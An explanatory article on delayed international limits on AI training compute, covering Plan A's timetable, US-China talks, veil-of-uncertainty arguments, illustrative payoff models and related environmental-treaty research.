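# AI compute limits agreed now that take effect years later

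## What a delayed limit on AI compute is

A delayed limit on AI compute is a rule that governments or companies adopt now but that takes effect some years later. From then on, nobody it covers may train an AI model with more than a stated amount of computing power. No rival powers are known to have such a rule in force. Some plans for slowing frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) include a version of it. These plans usually come from people who fear that companies and countries racing one another will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at practically every kind of thinking, before anyone can control it.

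One reason to delay a limit on AI compute is that inspectors and their equipment take time to get ready. A delay may also make the limit easier to agree on. Everyone has a fair idea who is ahead today and would be restricted by an immediate cap, but a cap that starts in 2033 would restrict whoever is ahead then, which is harder to predict. The delay may also make the cap easier to abandon, because the parties will know their positions by the time it restricts them.

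### Compute, caps and dates

A model learns when a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers over and over, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Training compute is the total count of arithmetic operations that go into training one model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. FLOP measures an amount, like litres of water. Chip makers advertise a rate, FLOP per second, and the two are easy to mix up. The rate gives the amount like this:

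*training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × fraction of the peak reached × seconds of training*

A compute cap is a rule forbidding training runs above a stated amount of computation. For example, suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, which is about the rating of an Nvidia H100. Running them at 40 percent of that peak for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would use about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would forbid this run, but the developer could keep all 10,000 chips and comply by stopping after 28 days.

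Adoption is the day the parties commit themselves to the rule, the effective date is the day it becomes binding, and the delay period is the time in between. If two countries adopt a cap in 2027 with an effective date of January 2033, a training run of any size stays legal for more than five years. The drafters also have to settle whether the cap covers a run that starts in December 2032 and finishes in March 2033, since a company would want to start such a run before the cap takes effect. An agreement can enter into force long before its cap does. The parties might have to give each other a list of their chips in the first month but not have to limit their training runs until years later, so it helps to check when each duty begins.

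Better algorithms, better data and cleverer researchers also improve AI, but proposals limit compute because inspectors can see it. Chips are also harder to smuggle out of a building than an algorithm, which a person can memorize. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips as the "fundamental substrate" of AI development. In the simplest method it discusses, which needs no new technology, inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Both governments would have to let the inspectors in. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, as the blogger Scott Alexander points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and most of the chips sit in data centers that are hard to hide because they are so large and use so much electricity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who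 now heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast that large data centers, which a government could declare, hold about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI. Kokotajlo advocates such agreements, and his figure may be optimistic.

The drawback of a compute cap is that it limits a proxy for capability. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a 2033 model just under the cap could be far more capable than a 2027 model that used the same amount of compute.

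### Four rules that look similar

Other rules have dates or waiting in them too, and people run them together with a delayed cap.

A phase-in starts with a small requirement that applies immediately, whereas a delayed cap requires nothing on the first day. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative ideas for domestic regulation from the AI Futures Project, describes a phase-in. Companies would first have to devote a low share of their compute, say 5 percent, to safety research whose code and results they publish. The regulator would adjust the rules until the research looked useful, then raise the share to perhaps 25 percent. When deciding whether to object, a company would know that it had to meet the first requirement right away.

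A sunset is a rule that ends on a set date. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision. The ban would have applied in full from the start and then lapsed, whereas a delayed cap doesn't restrict anyone until a later date. A law could combine the two, with a cap that takes effect in 2033 and expires in 2038.

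A conditional rule takes effect when a specified event happens. In the same set of proposals, the AI Futures Project models what would happen if companies had to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to serving outside customers and 25 percent to transparent safety research, starting once AI can fully automate software engineering. Nobody knows in advance when that will be, so the parties can't plan around the rule (or against it) as easily as they could if it had a fixed date. They can also argue about whether the event has happened yet.

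Those two floors leave 5 percent of compute for making models more capable. Unlike a cap in FLOP, which stays fixed until somebody changes it, this limit rises as a laboratory's total compute grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes for illustration that a laboratory at full speed gives half its compute to capability research and that its total compute doubles every six months. Going from 50 percent to 5 percent is a tenfold cut, which about 3.3 doublings would offset. On those assumptions, the laboratory would be back to its old amount of research compute in about 20 months while obeying the rule throughout.

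A delayed cap differs from a promise to negotiate later because the parties have already settled the number and the date, and changing either takes a new agreement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for the risks of rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. That could be useful groundwork, but it includes no limit, so a country that had agreed to all of it could still train whatever it liked in 2033 without breaking its word.

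### When the main proposals would bind

Most proposals for limiting AI development are not delayed limits. Their authors think the danger is close, and they want the brake on soon.

*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, is one of the earlier proposals to limit AI compute. Its main provision is a ban on developing AI above an agreed compute threshold. The parties would agree to this cap first and negotiate the agency that enforces it later.

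*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely, with no fixed end date. The drafters concede that the agreement would give up the US technological lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through verification, and cost industry and investors money, but they accept this because they think racing is worse. A start date many years off would fit poorly with that reasoning, since the race they want to stop would continue in the meantime.

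The AI Futures Project's first domestic option is also immediate: a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The project thinks the US could require companies to slow down today with essentially no further preparation, though preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is one of the rules triggered by an event. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a compute threshold above which developers face audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes that could order a pause if they found the risk unacceptable. A country could sign the treaty today and never face a pause, or face one within months, depending on what the audits find.

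That leaves Plan A, which comes closest to a delayed limit between rival powers.

### Plan A's timetable

Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story with supplements on how the plan's mechanisms would work. The project's announcement calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

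According to Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, the timetable has the US and China agreeing in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pausing frontier development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restarting it in 2040. On that reading, the delay period is six years and the limit lasts five.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Plan A's authors expect AI to dominate the 2028 US presidential election, with candidates proposing increasingly bold programmes, one of which becomes policy in 2029.

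In the years between the agreement and the pause, the two governments in *Introducing Plan A* take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate all the existing ones. They then move the chips into licensed data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips this way. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and at the same rate until the mid-2030s, when they stop raising it.

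Some limits take effect much earlier than 2035. The unofficial *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* recounts that the whole world halts new training runs for a time near the start of the plan. Training resumes only after long negotiations, under a regime in which companies must publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. A review, *plan a by ai 2040*, quotes a passage in which the participating countries also limit the growth of their total production of robots and compute to fourfold a year, with a US cap in 2032 of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips. (The reviewer thinks 2032 is rather late for this, since his own median date for a large labour shock, absent regulation, is 2031.) A production cap restricts how many chips a country has, but not how large a single training run may be.

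The three dates make Plan A look more like a pure delayed limit than it is. Semafor described it as a temporary pause on frontier research, which leaves out the years in which the two countries deliberately train stronger models. The 2035 pause is closer to a conditional rule than to a date in a treaty, because it depends on a level of capability. In the scenario, AI reaches the level of top human experts in 2035. If it got there in 2033, the pause would presumably begin then.

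The 2040 restart date is even less firm. Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) by then. Alexander treats the burst of progress after 2040 as a narrative convenience and writes that people should wait until 2100 if trustworthy AIs advise it.

Plan A puts its main stop so late partly because verification takes time to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that inspectors could probably verify rules on AI development in data centers "within a few years", given serious effort, including building and installing special-purpose hardware. *Introducing Plan A* estimates one to two years for the monitoring technology. Neither estimate clearly extends to six years. The rest of the delay is meant to allow time to develop AIs at the level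 of top experts, kept under guard, so that they can work on alignment during the pause.

Mowshowitz also describes an alternative that the same authors call Plan S, shutting down frontier development. They are sympathetic to it but think the deal would be unstable and hard to sell. In the versions they like best, the world first stops making frontier AI more capable, spends several years thinking, and then resumes. The limit in Plan S takes effect immediately and when it ends is an open question, whereas Plan A has AI advance under supervision for some years before the main stop.

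The people who proposed a delayed international deal may no longer want it as the first step. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

### Where US–China talks stand

At the end of 2026, the US and China are talking about AI, but no compute cap between them is known to be in force. Axios reported in September, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI after a summit between President Trump and President Xi. The US also announced a channel for AI incidents. The November understanding concerns human involvement in military decisions and does not limit the size of training runs.

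An incident channel helps once something has gone wrong, and a dialogue could one day lead to a limit. In the terms set out above, the two countries have something close to a promise to negotiate later. They have not agreed on the size of a limit, the date it would take effect, or a way for one side's inspectors to count the other side's chips.

Whether a delayed cap could do better depends on three things: whether the parties sign it, what they do during the delay, and whether the party that turns out stronger complies once it knows exactly what it must give up. In Plan A, China signs. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that China shares American worries about the speed of change, social disruption and existential risk, and that an enforced tie would suit it because it is losing the race. None of these motives depends on not knowing who will be ahead. During the delay, compute could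 keep accumulating. Kokotajlo expects it to keep growing under a deal, so that if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much.

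## Why not knowing who will be ahead can make a limit acceptable

A delayed cap may be easier to agree on because neither country can be sure which of them it will hold back. If the country now behind has taken the lead by the time the cap takes effect, it might regret the agreement and its rival might be glad of it.

This reasoning began, long before AI, as a way of thinking about fairness. The version relevant to treaties differs from the original in ways that are easy to miss.

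### The imagined veil and the real one

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know what their place in it would be. Rawls called this the veil of ignorance. A person behind the veil doesn't know whether she is rich or poor, so she can't tilt the rules in her favour. Harsanyi assumed that she would have an equal chance of being anybody and would maximise her expected well-being, so she would choose the rules with the highest average well-being. Rawls thought she would play safe and choose the rules under which the worst-off people do best.

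A Chinese diplomat negotiating a compute limit knows that she represents China, but she may not know whether a rule that starts in 2033 will help China or hurt it. Adrian Vermeule's *Veil of Ignorance Rules in Constitutional Law* (2001) distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from the kind in Rawls's veil of ignorance, using the example of a rule that will affect two people, A and B. Behind Rawls's veil, the person choosing the rule knows what it will do to A and to B but doesn't know which of them she is. Under a real constitution, she knows that she is A but can't tell whether A or B will gain more. An official who regulates the stock market can create the second kind of uncertainty by putting her shares in a blind trust. Somebody else then manages them, so she can't tell which of her decisions would make her richer.

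The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock applied this kind of uncertainty to voting rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). *Constitutional Uncertainties*, a later chapter about the book, describes how people who expect to dislike the coming proposals want a high threshold for passing them, while people who expect to like them want a low one. But neither preference is much use to a person who has to pick one rule for a long stream of decisions and can't foresee which side she will be on. She has to think about the burdens she would face on either side. The book's sixth chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, names two of them: the harm other people's behaviour does her, and the time and effort of reaching decisions together. People with quite different interests can weigh those burdens and end up wanting similar rules.

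*The Reason of Rules* (Brennan and Buchanan, 1985) is the usual reference for the phrase "veil of uncertainty". Vermeule cites it for the claim that the longer a rule will last, the less the people writing it can tell how it will affect them.

Oran Young's *The politics of international regime formation* (1989) applied this literature to the question of why countries set up joint arrangements for some cross-border problems but fail to do so for others that look similar. Political scientists call such arrangements regimes. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn, 1995) defines them as social institutions made up of the principles, norms, rules, procedures and programs that countries agree on for one issue. A regime can develop without anyone planning it, or a powerful country can induce others to accept its terms. The veil of uncertainty matters mostly for regimes that countries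 negotiate, because a negotiator can walk away.

A note in Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) defines the veil of uncertainty as whatever makes it hard to predict how an arrangement will affect a party's interests over time. This definition covers more than not knowing who will be ahead. If two countries agree today on a cap of 10^26 FLOP for 2033, neither knows what position it will hold by then or what a model trained with that much compute will be able to do. Even a country that felt sure of leading might not know how much it was giving up by accepting the cap.

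### Delay as a drafting device

Even a permanent cap usually fails to put countries behind a veil if it starts tomorrow. Vermeule explains that people care more about the near future than the distant future, and also know more about it. A rule that benefits a country greatly in its first two years can look attractive however uncertain the following thirty are. At the convention that drafted the US Constitution, George Mason told the other delegates that within a few years their descendants would be scattered through the lowest classes of society, so even a selfish man should look after every class. In many cases the delegates pursued their own states' short-term interests anyway.

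If a law can't take effect for six years, the lawmakers who pass it can't benefit from it next year, and all its effects fall in the period they can't foresee. Vermeule points out that the delay doesn't create any new uncertainty. People were already unsure about their distant interests, and the delay keeps their near-term interests from outweighing that uncertainty.

His clearest example is the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, under which a change in the pay of members of Congress can't take effect until after the next election of representatives. A member who expects to lose that election would want an immediate raise, but under the amendment the raise would go to whoever beats her.

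The amendment constrains a member with a safe seat much less, because that member can expect to still be in office when the raise takes effect. A country confident of leading in 2033 is in a similar position, so delaying a limit makes it easier to accept only for parties that are unsure where they will stand.

Starting a limit a fixed period after signing, rather than on a fixed date, also helps preserve uncertainty about who will benefit. Vermeule contrasts delay rules with the clause that stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. Congress passed its ban in 1807, when it knew exactly who would gain and lose. A cap dated January 2033 has the same weakness if the talks drag on until 2032, because most of the uncertainty will have gone by the time anyone signs. A cap that starts six years after signing would preserve that uncertainty however long the talks take.

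The constitutional examples are also easier than the AI case because their delays are already set. Congress can't shorten the wait before its pay rise, whereas the US and China would choose the delay themselves, and each would push for the date that suited it.

Vermeule's main worry about veil rules, which leave decision-makers unsure how a decision will affect them, is that they make people less active. Legislators with nothing to gain from a decision may not bother to make it. He thinks the framers of the Constitution accepted this because they feared an overactive Congress. But getting a compute cap through two governments takes hard work, and most of the officials who do it would leave office before the benefits arrive.

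### The argument and a worked example

The case for a delayed cap combines five claims:

- Neither country knows what its position will be on the effective date.
- Each judges the cap by how it would fare in the different positions it might hold.
- Their beliefs about who will be ahead are compatible.
- Side payments (money, technology, market access or other concessions) can't win over today's leader and make the delay unnecessary.
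- Whoever ends up ahead will keep to the cap.

A made-up example shows how the claims fit together. Two countries are racing. Without a cap, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. If there is no catastrophe, the country ahead gets 100 and the other gets 10. With a cap, the chance of catastrophe falls to 5 percent, and if it is avoided, the country ahead gets 60 and the other gets 40. Nobody has measured the actual probabilities or payoffs.

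Let *p* be the chance that a country is ahead when the cap takes effect. Its expected payoffs are:

*without the cap: 0.80 × (100p + 10(1 − p)) = 8 + 72p*

*with the cap: 0.95 × (60p + 40(1 − p)) = 38 + 19p*

The cap is the better choice if 53*p* is at most 30, that is, if *p* is at most about 0.57.

| Chance of being ahead | Expected payoff without the cap | Expected payoff with the cap |
|---|---|---|
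| 0 (certain to be behind) | 8 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 47.5 |
| 0.6 | 51.2 | 49.4 |
| 1 (certain to be ahead) | 80 | 57 |

A country that knows it will be ahead refuses the cap, because it would get 57 with the cap and 80 without it. It refuses even though the cap raises the two countries' joint total from 88 to 95. If each country has an even chance of being ahead, both sign, because the cap raises what each can expect from 44 to 47.5. Harsanyi's chooser would also sign, because the cap raises the average. Rawls's chooser would sign too if she compares what the country in the worse position can expect, which is 38 with the cap and 8 without it.

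Suppose that today's leader will still be ahead after *t* years with probability 0.5 + 0.5e^(−t/2). This probability is 1 today and falls towards one half as the lead fades. It is about 0.80 after one year, 0.68 after two and 0.57 after four. At 0.57 the leader will accept a cap, so it will sign one that starts in about four years but reject one that starts sooner. The laggard would accept a cap that starts today, so the two may bargain over the date, but both would accept one four years away.

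Delaying a cap helps when the danger is big enough to make the cap worthwhile for the two countries together but too small to persuade the country in front. If the cap in this example left the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent, each country, with even odds of being ahead, would expect 40 with the cap and 44 without it, so neither would sign even without knowing who will be ahead. If the country in front thought an uncapped race carried more than a 43 percent chance of catastrophe, it would sign an immediate cap even knowing it was ahead.

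### How unsure the countries have to be

In the example, both countries sign only if each one's chance of being ahead is between about 0.43 and 0.57. That is close to even odds, and a little inside knowledge could move either country's estimate out of the range.

The required delay depends on how quickly leads in AI fade, which is an empirical question. If the leader's advantage faded two and a half times as slowly (with *t*/5 in the formula instead of *t*/2), the earliest date it would accept would be ten years away. A lead might also not fade at all. If the country with the best AI can use it to build the next generation faster, its chance of staying ahead could remain well above 0.57 for as long as anyone can foresee, and no delay would be enough.

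The claim that each country judges the cap by its prospects also leaves out the political harm its government may face now. Both columns of the table describe what happens after the effective date, so a government that cares less about the distant future discounts both by the same proportion. It still prefers the same option, but less strongly. At even odds, each country gains 3.5 by signing. If it discounts the future by 10 percent a year, a gain of 3.5 four years away is worth about 2.4 today. The harm to a president from a bitter fight in the legislature could be greater than that.

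Countries that dislike risk can be much more willing to accept a limit. The example assumes that a payoff of 100 is ten times as good as a payoff of 10. If each country instead values a payoff by its square root, each additional gain matters less, and 100 is only about three times as good as 10. A country will then sign as long as its chance of being ahead is no more than about 0.84, and the leader will accept a limit that starts in nine months rather than four years.

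Rivalry makes a cap harder to agree on. If each country cared only about the gap between itself and the other, any gain to one from a cap would be a loss to the other, so no cap could make both better off. Governments presumably care about both their own welfare and their rank. The more they care about rank, the less their uncertainty about who will be ahead helps them agree on a cap.

### When both expect to win

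Suppose each country puts its own chance of being ahead at 0.6. They can't both be right, because the chances add up to 1.2. Each expects 51.2 from racing and 49.4 from the cap, so neither signs.

James Fearon studied the same problem between countries on the brink of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides lose something by fighting, so if they agree on who would probably win, they should be able to find a peaceful division that leaves both better off. Suppose each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the disputed territory's value by fighting, whoever won. If both think A has a 60 percent chance of winning, A will accept anything over 50 percent of the territory and B anything over 30 percent, which leaves 20 percent to bargain over. But if each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each will demand at least 60 percent, and no division can satisfy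 both.

Fearon argued that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to mislead, so the two don't simply share what they know and correct their estimates. Looking strong gets a country better terms, and some of its advantages only work if they stay secret. This seems likely to be a serious problem with AI. A government with a powerful unreleased model could prove it was ahead by demonstrating the model, but the demonstration would show its rival what was possible and perhaps hint at how to do it.

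Two countries can still agree to a limit if both are somewhat overconfident. In the example, each will sign if it puts its own chance of being ahead at 0.566 or lower. Above that, a payment from one to the other doesn't help, because each thinks it is the one making the sacrifice. If both put their chance at 0.6, each would want at least 1.8 from the other.

A looser cap might work better. If the payoffs under the cap were 70 for the country ahead and 30 for the other, a country that put its chances of being ahead at 0.6 would expect 51.3 from signing, slightly more than the 51.2 it would expect from not signing. Two optimistic countries can both like terms that favour the one ahead, since each expects to be ahead. But a cap this loose might not bring the risk of catastrophe down to 5 percent.

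Delay can make disagreement of this kind worse. Suppose that, under the original terms, the leader accepts the formula above, in which its advantage fades to even odds. The laggard is more optimistic. It thinks its own chance of being ahead starts at zero and climbs towards 0.7, following 0.7 × (1 − e^(−t/2)). The laggard will now sign only for a date less than about 3.3 years away, because after that it expects to be the one the cap holds back. The leader still insists on waiting at least four years, so no date suits both. Delay relies on both sides admitting that they are uncertain about who will be ahead, but a distant date also gives each side more room to believe that it will be.

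### Why the laggard can't simply pay

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain at no cost will strike any deal with a positive total gain, because the winners can compensate the losers. In the example, an immediate cap has a total gain of 7, since the known leader loses 23 (80 minus 57) and the laggard gains 30 (38 minus 8). If the laggard transferred 26 to the leader, the leader would end up with 83 instead of 80 and the laggard with 12 instead of 8. Both would be better off than in the race, without having to wait four years. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) uses Coase's reasoning to argue that a country that is behind can offer the leader a good enough share to settle early, and that both do better than if they wait.

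If side payments worked that smoothly, any delay beyond the time inspectors need to get ready would be a mistake, because it would let the race continue when the countries could have stopped it. So the argument for using delay to win agreement depends on side payments being difficult.

One difficulty with these payments is their size. The laggard in the example hands over 26 of the 38 it can expect under the cap, more than two thirds, which a government would probably struggle to explain to its public. Timing is also a problem, because no court can make either country keep its side of the deal. If the laggard pays in advance, the leader can take the payment and go back to racing. If it pays in instalments, it can stop once the leader has given up its advantage.

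*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models a version of this problem. Two countries do research over many periods, each building up a stock of knowledge, and luck determines when discoveries arrive. New technologies sometimes harm both countries. The first to reach transformative AI wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. In this model, the leader wants to pay the laggard to drop out of the race.

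The leader can't use cash to get the laggard to stop racing. A single large payment doesn't work because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Regular payments don't work either, because the leader has no reason to keep paying once the laggard is too far behind to catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it never agrees to the deal.

A deal can work if the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops pursuing the dangerous technology. The shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a reason to continue. Stafford and Trager compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers help other countries with civilian nuclear energy and those countries agree not to build weapons. In extensions of the model, the deal can survive even when neither side can fully observe what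 the other is doing.

When being first is worth a lot, the deal works only if the gap between the countries is neither too small nor too large. If ordinary AI advances are also quite valuable, the lagging country has to be close enough to force the leading country to bargain.

Sharing technology doesn't solve the problem of getting a leader to accept a cap, because a leader gains nothing from technology it already has. A country that is known to be behind already wants the cap. Alexander gave this as the reason China would sign Plan A, and the table supports it, since a country certain to be behind goes from 8 to 38. To persuade the leader, the laggard would have to offer something else, such as access to its markets, and keep offering it after the leader's advantage had gone.

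A distant effective date doesn't make such promises easier to believe. Vermeule discusses the Emoluments Clause of the US Constitution, which stops members of Congress from taking a federal job that Congress created, or raised the pay for, during their current term. If a president offers a senator such a job in return for her vote, she has to wait for it, and by then the president may have broken the promise or left office. The framers wanted to prevent these bargains, but the same problem makes it harder for two countries to trade a concession in 2033 for a signature in 2027.

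Delay helps where payments are this hard to arrange. If each country is equally likely to lead, each expects to gain 3.5 from the cap, without either having to pay the other. But whichever country leads in 2033 will still get 80 without the cap and 57 with it, so signing makes sense only if the countries have some reason to expect compliance.

### Forethought's model of shared resources

Forethought, a research nonprofit, has published the most detailed paper on deals that depend on uncertainty about AI, though it isn't about compute caps. Forethought considers whether the US and China should agree now to share the resources that advanced AI will make available, while neither knows which of them would otherwise take nearly everything. It calls that outcome a decisive strategic advantage.

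In the model, the country that gets this advantage ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1. Both countries agree on the odds of each getting it. Each values resources by their base-10 logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The winner's 10,000 units are worth 4 and the loser's 1 unit is worth 0. A country with probability *p* of winning therefore expects a value of 4*p*, the same as from a guaranteed 10^(4*p*) units.

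Each country values a coin toss between 10,000 units and 1 unit the same as 100 units for certain, so it would rather have a guaranteed 101. Together, the two countries need just over 200 units to prefer a deal. There are 10,000 to divide, so agreeing leaves a surplus of almost 9,800.

| Chance that the US wins | Surplus, out of 10,000 units |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 3,688 |
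| 0.99 | 879 |

The US and China would both accept an equal split as long as the chance that the US wins is between about 8 and 92 percent. Even if that chance is 99 percent, some deal is better for both than no deal, but the US would insist on about 91 percent of the resources, while China would settle for about 0.01 percent.

Forethought also argues that the expected surplus shrinks if the countries wait. News will move the odds, but two rational sides who share their information should expect no change on average, because otherwise they would already have changed their estimate. The surplus, however, falls more when the odds move away from even than it rises when they move the same distance towards even.

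Suppose that today the US has an 80 percent chance of ending up ahead, which gives the two countries a surplus of about 8,409 units. By next year the chance will be either 70 or 90 percent, with equal probability. The surplus rises to 9,353 at 70 percent and falls to 6,016 at 90 percent, for an average of about 7,685. Waiting a year therefore lowers their expected surplus by more than 700 units.

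According to the paper, if the countries split the surplus by a fixed rule, the country that is behind prefers to settle early rather than wait for its luck to change, while the leader has a reason to hold out. The weaker country can then make the side payment described in the previous section, giving the leader a bigger share now and funding it from the surplus that waiting would have destroyed.

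The paper connects this with Harsanyi. The more evenly uncertain the parties are about who will be ahead, the more their agreement resembles one that maximises everybody's welfare. Once they know who is stronger, the terms depend on what each could get by walking away. The veil of ignorance is only partial here, since both countries know who they are and have some idea of their chances.

### From shares of resources to a compute cap

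Forethought's results are much more encouraging than the cap example. An equal split remains acceptable at odds of 92 to 8, while the cap stops being acceptable once one country's chances rise above 57 percent. Much of the difference comes from assumptions that fit shared resources better than they fit compute.

Because resources are divisible, negotiators can adjust the split until both countries prefer it to a gamble, whatever the odds. But a cap is usually one number that applies to everyone, so negotiators can favour the leader only by raising it, which makes the cap less useful. They could regain some flexibility by giving the countries different caps or attaching payments, but then they would face the problems with payments again.

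The two deals also produce their gains differently. The countries in Forethought's example benefit because they strongly want to avoid the risk of ending up with almost nothing. If they valued 10,000 units at 10,000 times one unit, each would, at even odds, want slightly more than 5,000 units for certain. That adds up to more than there is to share, so the deal would disappear. The cap produces its gain by reducing the chance of catastrophe, which works even for countries that don't mind risk, but only if the cap makes the world safer. In the original example, with payoffs taken at face value, the joint gain from the cap is 7 whatever the odds are, and uncertainty spreads that gain so that neither country has to lose.

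The resource model also depends heavily on the logarithm, and it is debatable whether governments value resources that way. It implies that going from 5,000 units to 10,000 is worth about as much as going from 1 unit to 2. That seems plausible for comfort or survival, but less so for a government that believes its system ought to run the world, or that doesn't trust a rival with half of everything. Risk aversion would also make a cap more acceptable, as the square-root version of the example shows, but only to the extent that the decision-makers are risk-averse.

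In Forethought's model, the two countries learn about their chances of being ahead roughly as they might learn about the weather, which they can't influence. Real countries waiting for a cap to start can improve their chances by buying chips and training bigger models, and each knows that the other can do the same. The statistical argument that good and bad news average out doesn't cover these efforts.

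Forethought also warns that people who agree early to its own proposal may not yet understand what they are giving away. Vermeule sees the same trade-off in constitutions, where keeping decision-makers ignorant makes them fairer but less well informed. Negotiators setting a compute cap for 2033 would have to rely on today's knowledge of what a given amount of compute can do.

Forethought's argument about waiting applies only in part to a cap. It supports signing early, because if the countries wait until 2032 to negotiate, they will probably know who is ahead, and the leader will refuse. It doesn't support starting the cap late. In the example, the cap starts late only because the leader won't accept an earlier date, and the delay allows four more years of open racing, with whatever chance of catastrophe those years bring. If negotiators could win the leader over with a smaller concession,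 such as a somewhat higher cap, they should want the earliest start date the leader would accept.

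## Whether uncertainty has helped agreement in practice

The two-country example uses invented payoffs, so it can't show how often uncertainty about who will be ahead helps countries agree. Economists have studied the same idea in more detailed models of pollution treaties, in which a country can stay out and still enjoy the cleaner air. Evidence from real decisions is more limited, and includes psychology experiments on distant commitments and a US bill to create judgeships, which the Senate passed before a presidential election and the House passed after it.

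### Signing before or after the countries learn their stakes

*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) models three countries deciding whether to join a pollution treaty. Cutting pollution costs each country the same, but some benefit more than others. If they negotiate before learning who will benefit most, they all expect the same benefit and a treaty of all three can hold, but it can't if they negotiate afterwards.

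Finus and Pintassilgo, in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, a later working paper with the same main title, use a version with simple numbers. Each unit of pollution cut, wherever it happens, is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third. A country that cuts *y* units pays *y*²/2. The members of the treaty choose the cuts that give them the highest total payoff, and a country outside it looks after itself. If all three join, each cuts 6 units, because one more unit is worth 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 to the group. If one leaves, the other two keep cooperating but make smaller cuts. These assumptions give the following payoffs:

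| Value of one unit to the country | Payoff if all three join | Payoff if it alone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 |
| Average | 18 | 17 |

Once the countries know which row of the table they are in, the one with the least to gain leaves, because it gets 10.5 outside the treaty and 0 inside. No two countries can sustain a treaty by themselves, so all three act alone and their joint payoff falls from 54 to 29. A country that has to decide before it knows its row joins, because its average payoff is 18 inside the treaty and 17 outside.

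In that last case, which Finus and Pintassilgo call partial learning, countries sign, then learn their stakes, then decide how much to cut. This is the closest of their versions to a delayed cap. In Na and Shin's version, countries that sign early still don't know their stakes when they make the cuts. A country then expects exactly 18 whether it leaves or stays, so the treaty holds only if indifferent countries join.

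Uncertainty helps much less when many countries share the problem. Finus and Pintassilgo find that with four or more countries, the treaty has three members if countries join before learning their stakes and two if they join afterwards.

Side payments can make agreement possible without uncertainty. In the table, the three countries get a total of 54 from the full treaty, while the amounts they could get by leaving add up to 51. If the country with the most to gain pays 11 to the one with the least, no country gains by leaving, even though they all know the stakes. With nine or more countries, such payments make the treaty larger when countries learn their stakes first. Countries with very different stakes would make very uneven cuts on their own, so they save more by cooperating.

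*The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita, 2005) extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and allowed side payments. In this version, it made no significant difference whether countries negotiated before or after learning the stakes. How the remaining countries responded when one left mattered much more. If they all went back to acting alone, a treaty that included every country could hold with either timing. If they kept cooperating, leaving was too profitable for a treaty of four or more countries to survive, even when it was negotiated before anyone knew the stakes.

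Uncertainty seems most useful where payments are hard to arrange. Kolstad, in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, measures how difficult an agreement is by the side payments needed to leave every country better off, and finds that uncertainty makes agreement easier. But Finus and Pintassilgo (2013), in *The role of uncertainty and learning*, conclude that uncertainty helps only in exceptional conditions. Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, are also much more favourable to learning, using a climate model in which regions differ greatly and make payments to each other.

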